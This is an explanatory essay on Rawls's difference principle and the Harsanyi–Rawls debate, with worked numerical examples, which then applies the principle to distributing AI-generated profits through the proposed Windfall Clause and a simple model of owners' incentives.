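# Rawls's difference principle and the distribution of the benefits of advanced AI

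## What the difference principle says and how Rawls argues for it

The difference principle holds that economic inequalities are just only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. The American philosopher John Rawls (1999) proposed it in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised. People produce far more together than any of them could alone, but each would rather have a larger share of the product than a smaller one. Rawls asked which inequalities they could all accept if they regarded one another as free and equal, and the difference principle is part of his answer. Philosophers and economists have argued over that answer for half a century, and writers on artificial intelligence now borrow the principle when they ask who should gain from the technology. They usually borrow it without the rest of Rawls's theory, and this changes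 what it means.

### The two principles and what they govern

Rawls proposes two principles of justice, ranked in order of priority. The first gives each person an equal right to the widest system of basic liberties that everyone else can have as well. The main liberties he lists are the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, freedom of conscience and thought, the integrity of the person, the right to hold personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second principle has two parts. One requires that positions be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, so that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects whatever class they come from. The other, the difference principle, requires that inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", once society has saved what it owes to later generations.

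Rawls ranks liberty above opportunity, and opportunity above the difference principle. The ordering is "lexical", as in a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. Rawls imagines people willing to give up certain political rights for a large economic return. His ordering forbids that exchange, even if it would make the poorest richer. He makes an exception for societies whose conditions do not yet allow the liberties to take effect, but any restriction there must help bring about the conditions for equal liberty.

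Rawls's list of basic liberties does not include owning the means of production or unrestricted freedom of contract. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, places a person's home and belongings under the first principle, and productive assets, natural resources and commercial contracts under the difference principle. A factory owner therefore cannot reject a tax or a change in company law simply by calling ownership of the factory a basic liberty.

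Rawls's principles apply to what he calls the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, legal and economic institutions taken together. He starts there because these institutions shape people's prospects from birth, before anyone has done anything to deserve a better or worse start. He also treats the society as closed off from others, and warns that the same principles may not work for private associations or for relations between states. Nor do they cover handing out goods to needy people one already knows. A charity or firm that gives priority to the poorest may be acting well, but it is not thereby carrying out the difference principle.

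Rawls compares people's positions by their primary goods rather than their happiness. Primary goods are things useful for almost any plan of life, such as rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. In his revised account, they are what people need as citizens with two moral powers, a sense of justice and a capacity to form a conception of the good. Comparing primary goods requires less information than adding up happiness. Liberties and opportunities are already equal, so the comparison mostly concerns income, wealth and authority. And since only the lowest position counts, nobody has to work out how large a gain to a rich person would offset a poor person's loss.

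Rawls treats the least advantaged as a group rather than as the single unluckiest person. He admits that any boundary is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests including either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. He assumes that everyone in the group has needs and abilities in the normal range, and postpones the question of severe disability. Critics including Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum thought this a serious gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls agreed that the ordinary index would be unfair to people with serious disabilities, and he left their care to other principles. He also came to describe the least advantaged as people who do their share of productive work. On his view, people who can work but are unwilling to, where work is plentiful, must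 support themselves. Rawls meant the principle to divide the gains of cooperation among those who cooperate, not to impose a general duty to help whoever is worst off.

### Three societies

In this invented example, three groups of equal size could live under any of three economic systems, all of which secure the same liberties and opportunities. The numbers in the table are each group's lifetime prospects on an index of primary goods. Suppose that they also track well-being, so that we can apply other theories to the same table.

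| Society | Bottom group | Middle group | Top group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 14 | 20 | 32 | 22 |
| B | 11 | 30 | 61 | 34 |

Strict equality selects E. The average utility principle selects the arrangement with the highest average well-being, which is B, by 34 to 22. The difference principle selects A, because the bottom group gets 14 there and at most 11 in any other arrangement.

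Moving from E to A opens a gap of 18 between top and bottom, but it also gives the bottom group 4 more. Rawls sees no reason for that group to refuse, unless the sight of richer people makes its members miserable. His example is the entrepreneur, whose better prospects may encourage innovation and so raise the prospects of unskilled workers. He says he will not consider how far this is true. This omission matters because if the top group would do the same work for 25, and the bottom group could have part of the difference, then the top group's 32 in society A has no justification.

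The choice between A and B is harder. Rawls begins with a looser formula, that inequalities should be to everyone's advantage, and B satisfies it because every group does better there than in E. Economic efficiency doesn't settle the choice either. An arrangement is efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which rules out E but neither A nor B. The difference principle favors A because it ranks arrangements by how well the bottom group does. Moving from A to B gains the middle group 10 and the top group 29, but the bottom group loses 3. For Rawls, the better-off groups' expectations in B are excessive, since lowering them would improve the position of those at the bottom.

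That is a severe standard, and Rawls himself raises the obvious objection that a billion-dollar gain for the well placed could be just or unjust depending on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He replies that such cases do not arise. With equal liberties, open careers and widespread education, he argues, competition reduces the largest gaps, and the higher incomes that remain mostly pay for training and responsibility. This claim about how economies behave could be false of some economy. Rawls accepts that his reply depends on facts, and he thinks first principles may properly rest on general facts about society, provided those facts are true.

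Scholars also disagree about how far the principle pushes a society towards A. In a fourth system, C, the groups have 13, 16 and 20, and the bottom group cannot do better at that degree of inequality. David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana think the principle requires maximising the absolute position of the least advantaged, and so requires A rather than C. Freeman thinks citizens may decide democratically how much inequality to have, so long as whatever they allow works to the greatest benefit of the bottom group at that level. *A Theory of Justice* contains support for both readings. Rawls would call C "just throughout", though not the best just arrangement, but he also writes of simply maximising the expectations of the least favoured. The second formulation is more frequent in the book and more naturally leads to A.

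Several other rules are easily confused with the difference principle. The closest is leximin. In a variant of A with 14, 25 and 32, the bottom group is no better off than in A, so the plain difference principle ranks the two equally. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second worst-off positions, then the third, and so on. Rawls describes this version but sets it aside because he thinks that when the better-off stand to gain a great deal, there will surely be some way to pass part of the gain to the less well-off.

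Prioritarianism departs further, giving a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is but giving the worst-off no absolute priority. *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness* (Chung, 2022) quotes Derek Parfit's formula: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." The formula leaves open how much more, so a prioritarian can side with either Rawls or the utilitarians. If we score each group by the square root of its holding, B beats A, 16.6 to 13.9. A wins only under a much steeper weighting, such as minus one divided by the square of the holding.

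Under a floor constraint, society may maximise the average provided nobody falls below a set minimum. With a minimum of 10, society would choose B. With a minimum of 12, only A qualifies, and with 15, no option does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this dependence on the chosen minimum as a practical weakness, since citizens will keep arguing about where to set it and the better-off will keep trying to lower it. The difference principle at least settles the level, by requiring the bottom position to be as high as possible.

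### The original position

Rawls argues for the principle with a thought experiment he calls the original position, in which people choose the principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance. They do not know their class, talents, values or attitude to risk, or even which generation they belong to or how rich their society is. They do know the general facts of economics, politics and psychology. Each tries to secure as many primary goods as possible, and none of them is moved by affection or envy.

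The Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2026) gives a small example of choosing behind the veil of ignorance. Someone must choose a rule about who pays the lawyers in a lawsuit, without knowing whether they will be plaintiff or defendant, rich or poor. A rule that makes losing defendants, but never losing plaintiffs, pay both sides' costs looks less attractive to someone who may turn out to be the defendant. When people choose rules for a whole society behind the veil, they likewise can't tailor the rules to their own case, and they have nothing to bargain with. Rawls says that since they all face the same considerations, we can treat their agreement as the choice of a single person picked at random.

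The original position is in a sense rigged, since Rawls says he wants to define it "so that we get the desired solution". He defends the design by arguing that knowledge of one's own advantages would bias the outcome, and that nobody deserves their place in the distribution of talents any more than their starting place in society. He also tests the resulting principles against considered judgments about justice. The original position is better seen as a way to work out what a commitment to fairness implies than as a proof addressed to someone who lacks that commitment.

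Rawls first argues informally for what people would choose there. No one can reasonably expect more than an equal share, and no one has reason to accept less, so they begin with equality. They then allow inequalities that make everyone better off, and those who gain least have "a veto". But if the bottom group can veto only arrangements that do not improve on equality, it cannot exclude B, which gives it 11 instead of 10. To exclude B, it must be able to insist on A, and Rawls needs a further argument for why the lowest position should also decide between A and B.

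### Maximin and its three conditions

The further argument uses maximin, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best. For a person behind the veil of ignorance choosing among E, A and B, the worst outcomes are 10, 14 and 11, so maximin selects A. The economist John Harsanyi's rival proposal is, in essence, that the person should assume an equal chance of landing in each group and choose the option with the highest expected result, which is B.

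Maximin and the difference principle are different, though they select the same society here. Maximin is a rule for an individual choosing under uncertainty, while the difference principle is a rule of justice for institutions. Someone might follow maximin when buying insurance and have no view about justice, or accept the difference principle for reasons unrelated to risk. In the revised book Rawls avoids the name "maximin criterion" for his principle, partly because it suggests that his case depends on extreme aversion to risk. He was not consistent about this, which makes much of the later confusion understandable. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) uses the name for the principle of justice, while insisting that it is very different from the rule of choice. Shenoy and Martin cite three of his writings from the 1970s that describe the difference principle as a maximin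 principle.

Maximin is not a sensible rule for every choice. Rawls discusses a choice between an option that yields either 0 or *n* and one that yields either 1/*n* or 1. When *n* is a million, following maximin means giving up a chance of a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls therefore defends the rule only for situations with three features, and argues that the original position has them to a high degree.

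1. The person choosing has no sound basis for probabilities. Behind the veil people cannot list the possible societies in any detail, let alone say how likely each is or where they would stand in it. They must also be able to justify the choice to their descendants, who will live with it.

2. The person cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin secures. Rawls relies here on the priority of liberty: people who rank their basic liberties above money will not stake them on a larger income. He spends much of the book arguing that the minimum under his two principles is a satisfactory one.

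3. The alternatives have outcomes that one could hardly accept. Under some conditions a utilitarian principle might justify serfdom, or at any rate serious losses of liberty for some people, if others gained enough. Rawls leaves open whether it ever would. With a safe alternative at hand, the people in the original position have no good reason to take the chance.

Together these conditions make a strong case for choosing the two principles over utilitarianism alone, but a much weaker case for the difference principle by itself. Every society in the table already has equal liberties, and the bottom group in B has 11, compared with 10 under strict equality. If 10 was tolerable, 11 is too, so the third condition fails, which removes most of the reason for focusing on the worst outcome. In a preface dated 1990, Rawls himself distinguished the two comparisons. He thought his principles were clearly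 better than average utility alone. He conceded that his case was "less evident" against a mixed view, which keeps the liberties and fair opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility, and that it was unlikely ever to be as strong as the argument for liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in his later work he also conceded that maximin cannot establish the difference principle against a rival that protects the basic liberties and guarantees a decent minimum. For that comparison he turned to reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should not gain at the expense of those who have less.

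## Harsanyi's critique and the replies to it

The economist John Harsanyi accepted the veil of ignorance but thought that people choosing behind it would be utilitarians. He had published a version of the thought experiment in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953) and again in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), before Rawls's first paper on the subject in 1957. William Vickrey had the idea even earlier. Arrow's *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973) traces it to a 1945 article by Vickrey that was mostly about something else, and remarks that all later writers had overlooked it.

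### From an equal chance to average utility

Harsanyi wanted to separate moral judgments about a society from personal preferences. A rich man who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official is only expressing a preference. He would be making a moral judgment if he chose between the two systems without knowing what his position would be in either.

Suppose the society has *n* members, and write *u*₁ for the utility, or well-being, that the first member would have under some arrangement, *u*₂ for the second member's, and so on. The person choosing assumes the same chance, 1/*n*, of being each member. This is the equiprobability assumption. The person also maximises expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the option with the largest total. The chance of being the first member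 contributes *u*₁/*n*, the chance of being the second contributes *u*₂/*n*, and the whole arrangement is worth

*u*₁/*n* + *u*₂/*n* + … + *u*ₙ/*n* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*

which is the average utility of its members. In the earlier example, where the three groups get 14, 20 and 32 in society A and 11, 30 and 61 in society B, Harsanyi's chooser therefore takes B.

The arithmetic is simple, but it requires utilities that we can compare between people. Harsanyi's chooser has to imagine having another person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances. For example, people judging a fish-heavy diet in a student dormitory should ask whether the students like fish rather than consult their own tastes. Harsanyi admits that we often get such comparisons wrong, but he thinks they still make sense because the same basic psychological laws apply to everyone.

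His 1955 paper contains a second argument for utilitarianism that does not assume an equal chance, so rejecting that assumption is not enough to avoid utilitarianism. The argument assumes that individual preferences and moral judgments both obey expected utility theory. It also assumes that a prospect is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, a condition that *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Ex-Ante Pareto. These assumptions imply that the value of an arrangement is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and a further assumption of equal treatment makes the weights equal.

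### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi's review of Rawls's book, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), describes a New Yorker with two job offers. The New York job is dull and badly paid. The Chicago job is interesting and well paid, but it starts the next day, so taking it means flying, and planes occasionally crash. Because the worst result of going is death and the worst result of staying is a poor job, maximin requires staying, however safe the flight and however attractive the Chicago job. The same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street or getting married.

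Someone who maximises expected utility weighs the crash by its likelihood. If death has a value of 0, the New York job 40 and the Chicago job 100, flying is the better choice unless the chance of a crash is above 60%.

Rawls did not dispute this, and he later agreed that following maximin in ordinary decisions would be irrational. The New Yorker in Harsanyi's example knows roughly how often planes crash and cares a lot about the better job, so the case does not meet two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin. Harsanyi replies that maximin gives sensible advice only where expected utility would give nearly the same advice, which would make maximin redundant at best.

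The example refutes maximin only as a general rule. It is more of a problem for Rawls in the choice between A and B, where the chooser doesn't risk an outcome as bad as a plane crash in either society.

### The antibiotic and the school budget

Harsanyi's other examples are about justice rather than prudence. Two patients have pneumonia, and their doctor has enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. The second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires giving the drug to the second patient, who is worse off. In another case, a society has spare resources that it cannot divide. It can teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or it can give someone with a severe intellectual disability training that might, at best, teach him to tie his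 shoelaces. Harsanyi says the principle again favors the smaller benefit, however many people would have to give up their education to provide it. Arrow has a similar worry about medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but are so expensive that they reduce everyone else to poverty.

Rawls answered in 1974 that his criterion is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not cover small-scale questions, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. In a postscript to his review, Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He replaced the two patients with several hundred thousand, and asked whether a country should give priority in medical care to those who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly sick. He enlarged the education case in the same way. Then he asked how many people Rawls thought had to be involved before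 the principles of morality changed.

That last question is beside the point, because Rawls distinguishes a society's basic institutions from the decisions people make within them, and a small country has basic institutions just as a large one does. But a national health system is plausibly one of those institutions, so the enlarged cases need a different answer. Rawls could answer that a rich cancer patient is not among the least advantaged as he defines them.

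That answer leaves Harsanyi's patients to other principles. But as Arrow points out, a person with haemophilia who needs $4,000 of treatment a year, in 1973 prices, is worse off than a healthy person on the same income. Rawls could add health to the list of primary goods, but then he would have to say how much money a given amount of health is worth, which is the kind of comparison he introduced primary goods to avoid.

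The objection also applies to cases that don't involve illness. The difference principle forbids a policy that would cost the poorest workers a few dollars a year and double everyone else's income. Rawls replies that such cases do not arise, but his reply assumes close-knittedness, his term for a tight link between the fortunes of rich and poor. Arrow thinks this assumption is clearly false, since a government can cut the top rate of income tax and welfare payments at the same time. He adds that if it were true, the difference principle would have no distinctive consequences, because the best policy for the poorest would also maximize total utility.

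A better reply is Rawls's hope that society can pass on some of the gain. If the government can tax the doubled incomes to compensate the poorest workers, the difference principle allows the policy combined with that compensation. Harsanyi's objection still holds if the government can't do this, perhaps because the tax would destroy the gain.

Rawls also objected that utilitarianism treats a loss to one person as made good by a larger gain to another, and so uses the first person merely as a means. Harsanyi answered that refusing someone a resource he has no prior claim to is not using him, and that if it were, refusing the healthy patient a cure for the sake of the dying one would be a worse case of it. Arrow likewise points out that the difference principle uses the talents of the able to benefit others. Chung explains that Rawls nevertheless sees an asymmetry because he regards the better-off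 as already compensated by the advantages they gain from cooperation, to which they had no prior claim. Rawls's objection therefore depends on his idea of reciprocity and is only as strong as his argument for it.

### A probability near one

Rawls denied that people behind the veil have any sound basis for probabilities, but Harsanyi thought they could not avoid using them. When a rational person is offered a free choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses, they will choose one, which reveals whether they put the candidate's chances above or below a half. In the same way, Harsanyi argued, someone who follows maximin behaves as if the worst outcome were nearly certain, and he thought nothing could justify such a pessimistic estimate.

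Suppose people take the numbers for A and B at face value and think they are equally likely to land in the middle group or the top group. They would then choose A only if they thought their chance of landing in the bottom group was about 87% or more.

People can also choose cautiously without making a gloomy estimate. Someone who accepts a one-third chance of being in each group will still choose A if avoiding poverty matters enough to them. And people do not always act on probabilities. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres 2021) describes a well-known two-urn problem. The first urn holds 51 red balls and 49 white ones, and the second holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when a red ball wins $10, and they still prefer it when a white ball wins. No single estimate fits both choices, since the first implies that the second urn has fewer than 51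 red balls and the other implies that it has more. These people are avoiding unknown odds rather than making a pessimistic guess about them. According to Peres, they often remain attracted to the first urn even after noticing the inconsistency. Harsanyi can call this preference irrational, but that is a different criticism from saying that it rests on an absurd belief.

Rawls also claimed that a cautious choice would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi replied that any descendant outside the worst-off group could complain that an ancestor had sacrificed their medicine or education for a slight benefit to someone else. That complaint and the complaint of a descendant left badly off by a riskier choice both seem legitimate, and probability theory can't determine which is more serious.

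Harsanyi gives a better defence of the equal-chance assumption in a footnote. It can be read as a moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight at the outset, rather than as an estimate. Rawls's point about missing evidence is then irrelevant. But a Rawlsian can also treat looking first at the worst position as a moral principle, and then the charge that this assigns the worst position a probability near one is irrelevant too.

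### Saving for richer generations

If technology keeps making people richer, each generation is poorer than the next, so its saving transfers wealth from the poor to the rich. Harsanyi concludes that the difference principle would require zero net saving. Arrow thinks it could even require a generation to run down the capital it inherited. He allows an exception for a growing population without technological progress, which has to save to keep capital per person constant. The required saving rate is population growth multiplied by the ratio of capital to annual output. If the population grows by 1% a year and capital is worth three years' output, society should save 3% of its income.

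Rawls saw the problem and added a separate principle for saving, which limits the difference principle. He assumed that people in the original position represent family lines, care about their descendants, and agree on how much each generation should save for the next. Harsanyi called this assumption ad hoc, since these people are otherwise indifferent to one another. Arrow asked why Rawls should allow concern for one's family but not for one's nation. He also pointed out that if family feeling is the only reason to save, people without children should not have to pay for schools. In the revised edition, Rawls added the requirement that people choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed, which does not depend on affection.

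Utilitarians have the opposite problem. In 1928 the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey showed that, on assumptions that seem reasonable, a utilitarian society might have to save much more than half its income. Harsanyi argues for a lower figure because he thinks extra wealth will do later generations less good than Ramsey supposed. Investments become obsolete, for example, as canals did when the railways came. Saving is a problem for both sides, but the objection does show that the difference principle cannot tell us how to divide gains between people alive now and people who will live later. Rawls accepted this when he wrote a separate principle for dividing gains between generations.

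### Whether gambles measure well-being

Harsanyi measures utility by people's choices between gambles, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, Harsanyi infers that $1,000 has at least a thousand times as much utility for that person as $5. Rawls objected that such numbers reflect an attitude to gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that people accept poor odds because they want the prize very much. If a student would run serious financial risks to go to university, that is evidence of how much the education matters to her, and a just society may take this into account.

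That is often true, but it does not fully answer Rawls. Two people might benefit equally from any given income even though one of them hates risk. They would choose differently between gambles, so we would infer different utilities for them, although money does the same for both their lives. Arrow had once denied that these utilities have any bearing on welfare. He came to see the matter differently because of Vickrey's and Harsanyi's argument that someone with an equal chance of being anyone faces a gamble. That explains why someone behind the veil would use these utilities to choose. It does not settle whether the utilities also measure how well people's lives go, as they must if Harsanyi's average is to be an average of well-being.

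### How far the two views converge

The same question affects how different the two theories are in practice. So far the numbers for A and B have stood for well-being itself. Suppose instead that they stand for something like income, and that each extra unit matters less the more a person already has. A standard formula gives someone with *x* units a utility of

*x*^(1−*r*)/(1−*r*)

where *r* measures aversion to risk. (At *r* = 1 the formula breaks down, and the logarithm of *x* takes its place.) At *r* = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone with 10 as to someone with 20. At *r* = 3, it is worth eight times as much. The table gives, for each society, the equal holding that would produce the same average utility.

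| *r* | Society A | Society B | Higher average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 34.0 | B |
| 1 | 20.8 | 27.2 | B |
| 2 | 19.6 | 21.3 | B |
| 3 | 18.7 | 17.6 | A |
| 10 | 15.7 | 12.4 | A |
| No limit | 14.0 | 11.0 | A |

A utilitarian switches from B to A a little above *r* = 2.5. As *r* grows, each society's value falls towards the holding of its bottom group, so maximin is a limiting case of average utility. Arrow worked this out in general form and concluded that Rawls was wrong to think that average utilitarians must be indifferent to risk.

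They still disagree at any particular value of *r*. If B gave its upper two groups 100 each, instead of 30 and 61, it would have the higher average utility even at *r* = 3, but the difference principle would still choose A. Chung describes an intermediate position proposed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, who keeps the equal chance but has a risk-averse chooser give extra weight to the worse outcomes. On her view, everyone's well-being counts, but that of the relatively worse off counts more.

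Harsanyi saw a practical use for maximin. Economists were already applying it to income tax by 1974, and he agreed that it suited the purpose, since it requires much less information about how different people's utilities compare than utilitarianism does. If a study based on maximin found that the top rate of tax should be 50%, a utilitarian could conclude that the right rate was no higher than that, and perhaps only a little lower. But he would not accept an approximation as a basic moral principle, because he thought such principles have to be exactly right.

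Chung's own argument goes further in Harsanyi's favor. He models an economy in which people respond to incentives, and finds that utilitarian institutions give everyone more well-being than Rawls's principles do when people's productive abilities differ enough. This is possible because the difference principle maximises the primary goods of the worst-off rather than their well-being. Where Chung's conditions hold, people behind the veil can choose utilitarianism without settling the disputes about risk and probability.

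### Reciprocity instead of maximin

Rawls argues from reciprocity in his later work, *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). The rival view, which he calls restricted utility, maximises average utility once the liberties, fair opportunity and a social minimum are secure. He argues that people who regard one another as equals start from an equal division. They accept inequalities as long as both the better-off and the worse-off gain, and stop where the better-off could gain more only at the expense of the worse-off. In the example, they move from strict equality, where everyone has 10, to A, but not to B.

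Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that this result depends on the order of the comparisons. B also makes every group better off than under strict equality. Had people gone straight to B, the middle and top groups could complain that a later move to A benefited the bottom group at their expense. In Rawls's diagram, the rate of redistributive tax keeps falling along the path from equality to the utilitarian optimum. Otsuka sees no reason why people must consider those rates in sequence, beginning with the highest.

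Otsuka grants that A differs from B in one respect if the same people are at the bottom in both. In A, none of the better-off group's advantage comes from the bottom group having less than it could have had. But a condition of that kind already favors the worse-off, and it does not follow from the idea of mutual benefit measured from equality. Otsuka believes it can follow from a more personal form of reciprocity, which concerns whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been.

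Rawls has another argument that does not depend on the starting point. Under restricted utility, the worse-off must accept less over their whole lives so that people who already have more can have even more. He considers this an extreme demand, and a greater one than the difference principle makes of the better-off. How much greater depends on the case. Choosing B over A reduces what the bottom group gets by about a fifth. Choosing A over B reduces what the top group gets by nearly half, but still leaves it with more than twice as much as the bottom group.

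Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks that neither man won, because they were modelling different moral ideals rather than disagreeing about how to apply decision theory. That seems right about Harsanyi's objections involving the Chicago job and the probability near one, which concern how people should choose under uncertainty. It does not help Rawls with the policy that costs the poorest a few dollars and doubles everyone else's income. If the poorest cannot be compensated, that case counts against Rawls's ideal itself, so even people who reject Harsanyi's decision theory need to answer it.

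## Applying the principle to wealth created by AI

Rawls hoped that when the better-off gain a great deal, society can find a way to pass part of the gain to the poorest. The best-known plan for doing this with AI is the Windfall Clause, under which AI firms would commit in advance to donate a share of any extremely large future profits. The proposal was not derived from Rawls, and the difference principle would require much more.

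### The Windfall Clause

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop AI far more capable than themselves only for the benefit of all humanity. He thought a company could respect this principle and still reward its investors. Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and the company would divide anything above that evenly among all people, or by some other universal moral standard. An even division would not follow the difference principle, because the rich would receive as much as the poor.

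In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) outlined a contract based on the suggestion. They measure a firm's annual profits as a share of world output, so the thresholds rise as the economy grows. In their illustration, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. A firm with profits equal to 2% of world output would owe about a tenth of them. In another example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060 owes $488 billion.

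"The Windfall Clause" proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. It leaves open whether to divide the money by country or by person, and whether poorer countries should receive more or receive it sooner. It sketches three possible recipients. One is a fund whose experts pay for whatever projects raise global welfare most, which is close to utilitarianism. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. The paper also gives a mix of reasons for sharing the money, most of which a utilitarian could accept: extreme inequality may be bad in itself, a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and concentrated wealth can bring unrest and political domination.

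Companies that do little besides developing AI earn far too little to owe anything. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a firm would owe its first dollar only after earning over $100 billion in annual profit, and the 20% rate would start above $1 trillion. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). It would owe nothing even if all its revenue were profit. The same is true of its rival Anthropic, which had revenue of about $17 billion that quarter, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Large technology companies with other businesses are much closer to the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues put Apple's 2018 profits at about 0.06% of world output.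 Alphabet, which owns the AI developer Google DeepMind, earned about $120 billion before tax in 2024, mostly from advertising. That is slightly more than 0.1% of world output, so Alphabet would have owed a small donation under these brackets.

AI has already made some people extremely rich, because share prices rise long before profits arrive. The Economist's *How to share AI riches* (2026) values Jensen Huang's stake in the chipmaker Nvidia at $175 billion, fifty times what it was worth seven years earlier. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). O'Keefe and colleagues considered tying the Windfall Clause to a firm's market value instead of its profits, but noted that a firm might then have to pay while making no profit. They also warned that firms would be less willing to sign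 once windfall profits looked likely. These valuations suggest that investors now take the prospect of very large profits seriously, so firms may already be becoming less willing to sign.

### How much owners may keep

O'Keefe and colleagues chose rates that firms might accept and could pay while remaining able to compete. Under the difference principle, the rate would be whichever one leaves the least advantaged best off. The money would go to them, unless equal payments to everyone served them better, perhaps because voters protect a benefit they all receive. The principle would work through tax and company law rather than donations.

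An invented example shows how the rate depends on incentives. Suppose AI firms would earn 100 if their owners could keep everything, and that giving a share *s* to the worst-off reduces total profits to 100(1 − *cs*²). The number *c* measures how much production depends on rewarding owners. The worst-off then receive

100*s*(1 − *cs*²) = 100(*s* − *cs*³)

This is largest when 1 − 3*cs*² = 0, which gives *s* = 1/√(3*c*). If *c* is 1/3 or less, the formula gives a share of 100% or more, so the best feasible share is 100%.

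| *c* | Best share for the worst-off | Total profits | Worst-off receive | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67 | 22 | 44 |
| 1 | 58% | 67 | 38 | 28 |
| 1/2 | 82% | 67 | 54 | 12 |
| 1/3 | 100% | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| 1/10 | 100% | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The less AI production depends on rewarding owners, the less inequality the principle allows. At *c* = 1, owners may keep 28, because taking more from them would shrink the fund. A share of 10%, roughly what the Windfall Clause would take from a firm earning 2% of world output, would give the worst-off about 10 instead of the 38 they could have had. A share of 50% would give them 37.5, so they lose very little if the rate is slightly off the best one.

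Nobody knows the real value of *c*, and it probably changes over time. It is unlikely to be small at present. Investors cover OpenAI's losses because they expect large profits later, and they would stop if they expected the government to take all of those profits. In a comment on *FHI Report*, an online summary of the Windfall Clause, Larks considered an investment that returns 20% before tax. If corporate tax takes a quarter of the return and the clause takes half, the investor is left with 5%, which is probably too little to justify the risk. O'Keefe conceded that the clause would discourage some innovation, but thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

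Once AI systems do most of the research and run the data centres, *c* might fall close to zero. A policy of letting owners keep what they need now and taking everything later would fail, because investors who foresaw it would not invest now. The principle therefore has to apply to rules that people can rely on for decades, rather than to a rate that is reset each year. Even then, it doesn't determine how much growth the present poor should give up for future generations, which was the problem with saving that Harsanyi and Arrow raised. The example also leaves out what the worst-off gain as customers. If lower investment delays a cheap medicine, a larger fund may not make up for the delay.

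In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), the philosopher G. A. Cohen asks why talented people should need the incentive at all, and compares them to a kidnapper. Parents should perhaps pay a ransom if that is the only way to get their child back, but the kidnapper can't use this to justify his demand, because he is the one who made paying necessary. An AI founder who warns that high taxes would slow development is likewise partly describing what he would choose to do. If founders and investors were willing to do the same for less money, *c* would be lower and the principle would allow them less.

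Rawls's defenders reply that the principle governs institutions, and that within just institutions people may choose their work and pursue their own aims. Cohen thought it arbitrary to exempt personal choices, because they also have large effects on the poor. His objection seems much stronger against a founder who is already a billionaire than against a pension fund, which owes its members a return and can invest elsewhere. Much of the money invested in AI comes from investors with such obligations, so *c* would not fall to zero even if every founder agreed with Cohen.

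Robert Nozick objected to the difference principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a million basketball fans who each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, leaving him $250,000 richer. If the fans were entitled to their money and gave it up freely, Nozick thinks nobody else has a claim on it. By the same reasoning, if customers willingly pay for a chatbot, the profits belong to the company and society has no claim to a share.

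The Rawlsian answer is that laws of property, contract and tax determine what a company owns, and the question is which laws are just. A company that earns its profits under a tax it knew about never had a right to the full pre-tax amount. Rawls adds that many exchanges, each fair on its own, can together concentrate wealth enough to destroy fair opportunity, so institutions must keep correcting for this. This is a good answer to anyone who treats pre-tax profit as a natural fact, but it will not persuade someone who thinks, as Nozick did, that strong property rights exist before any laws do.

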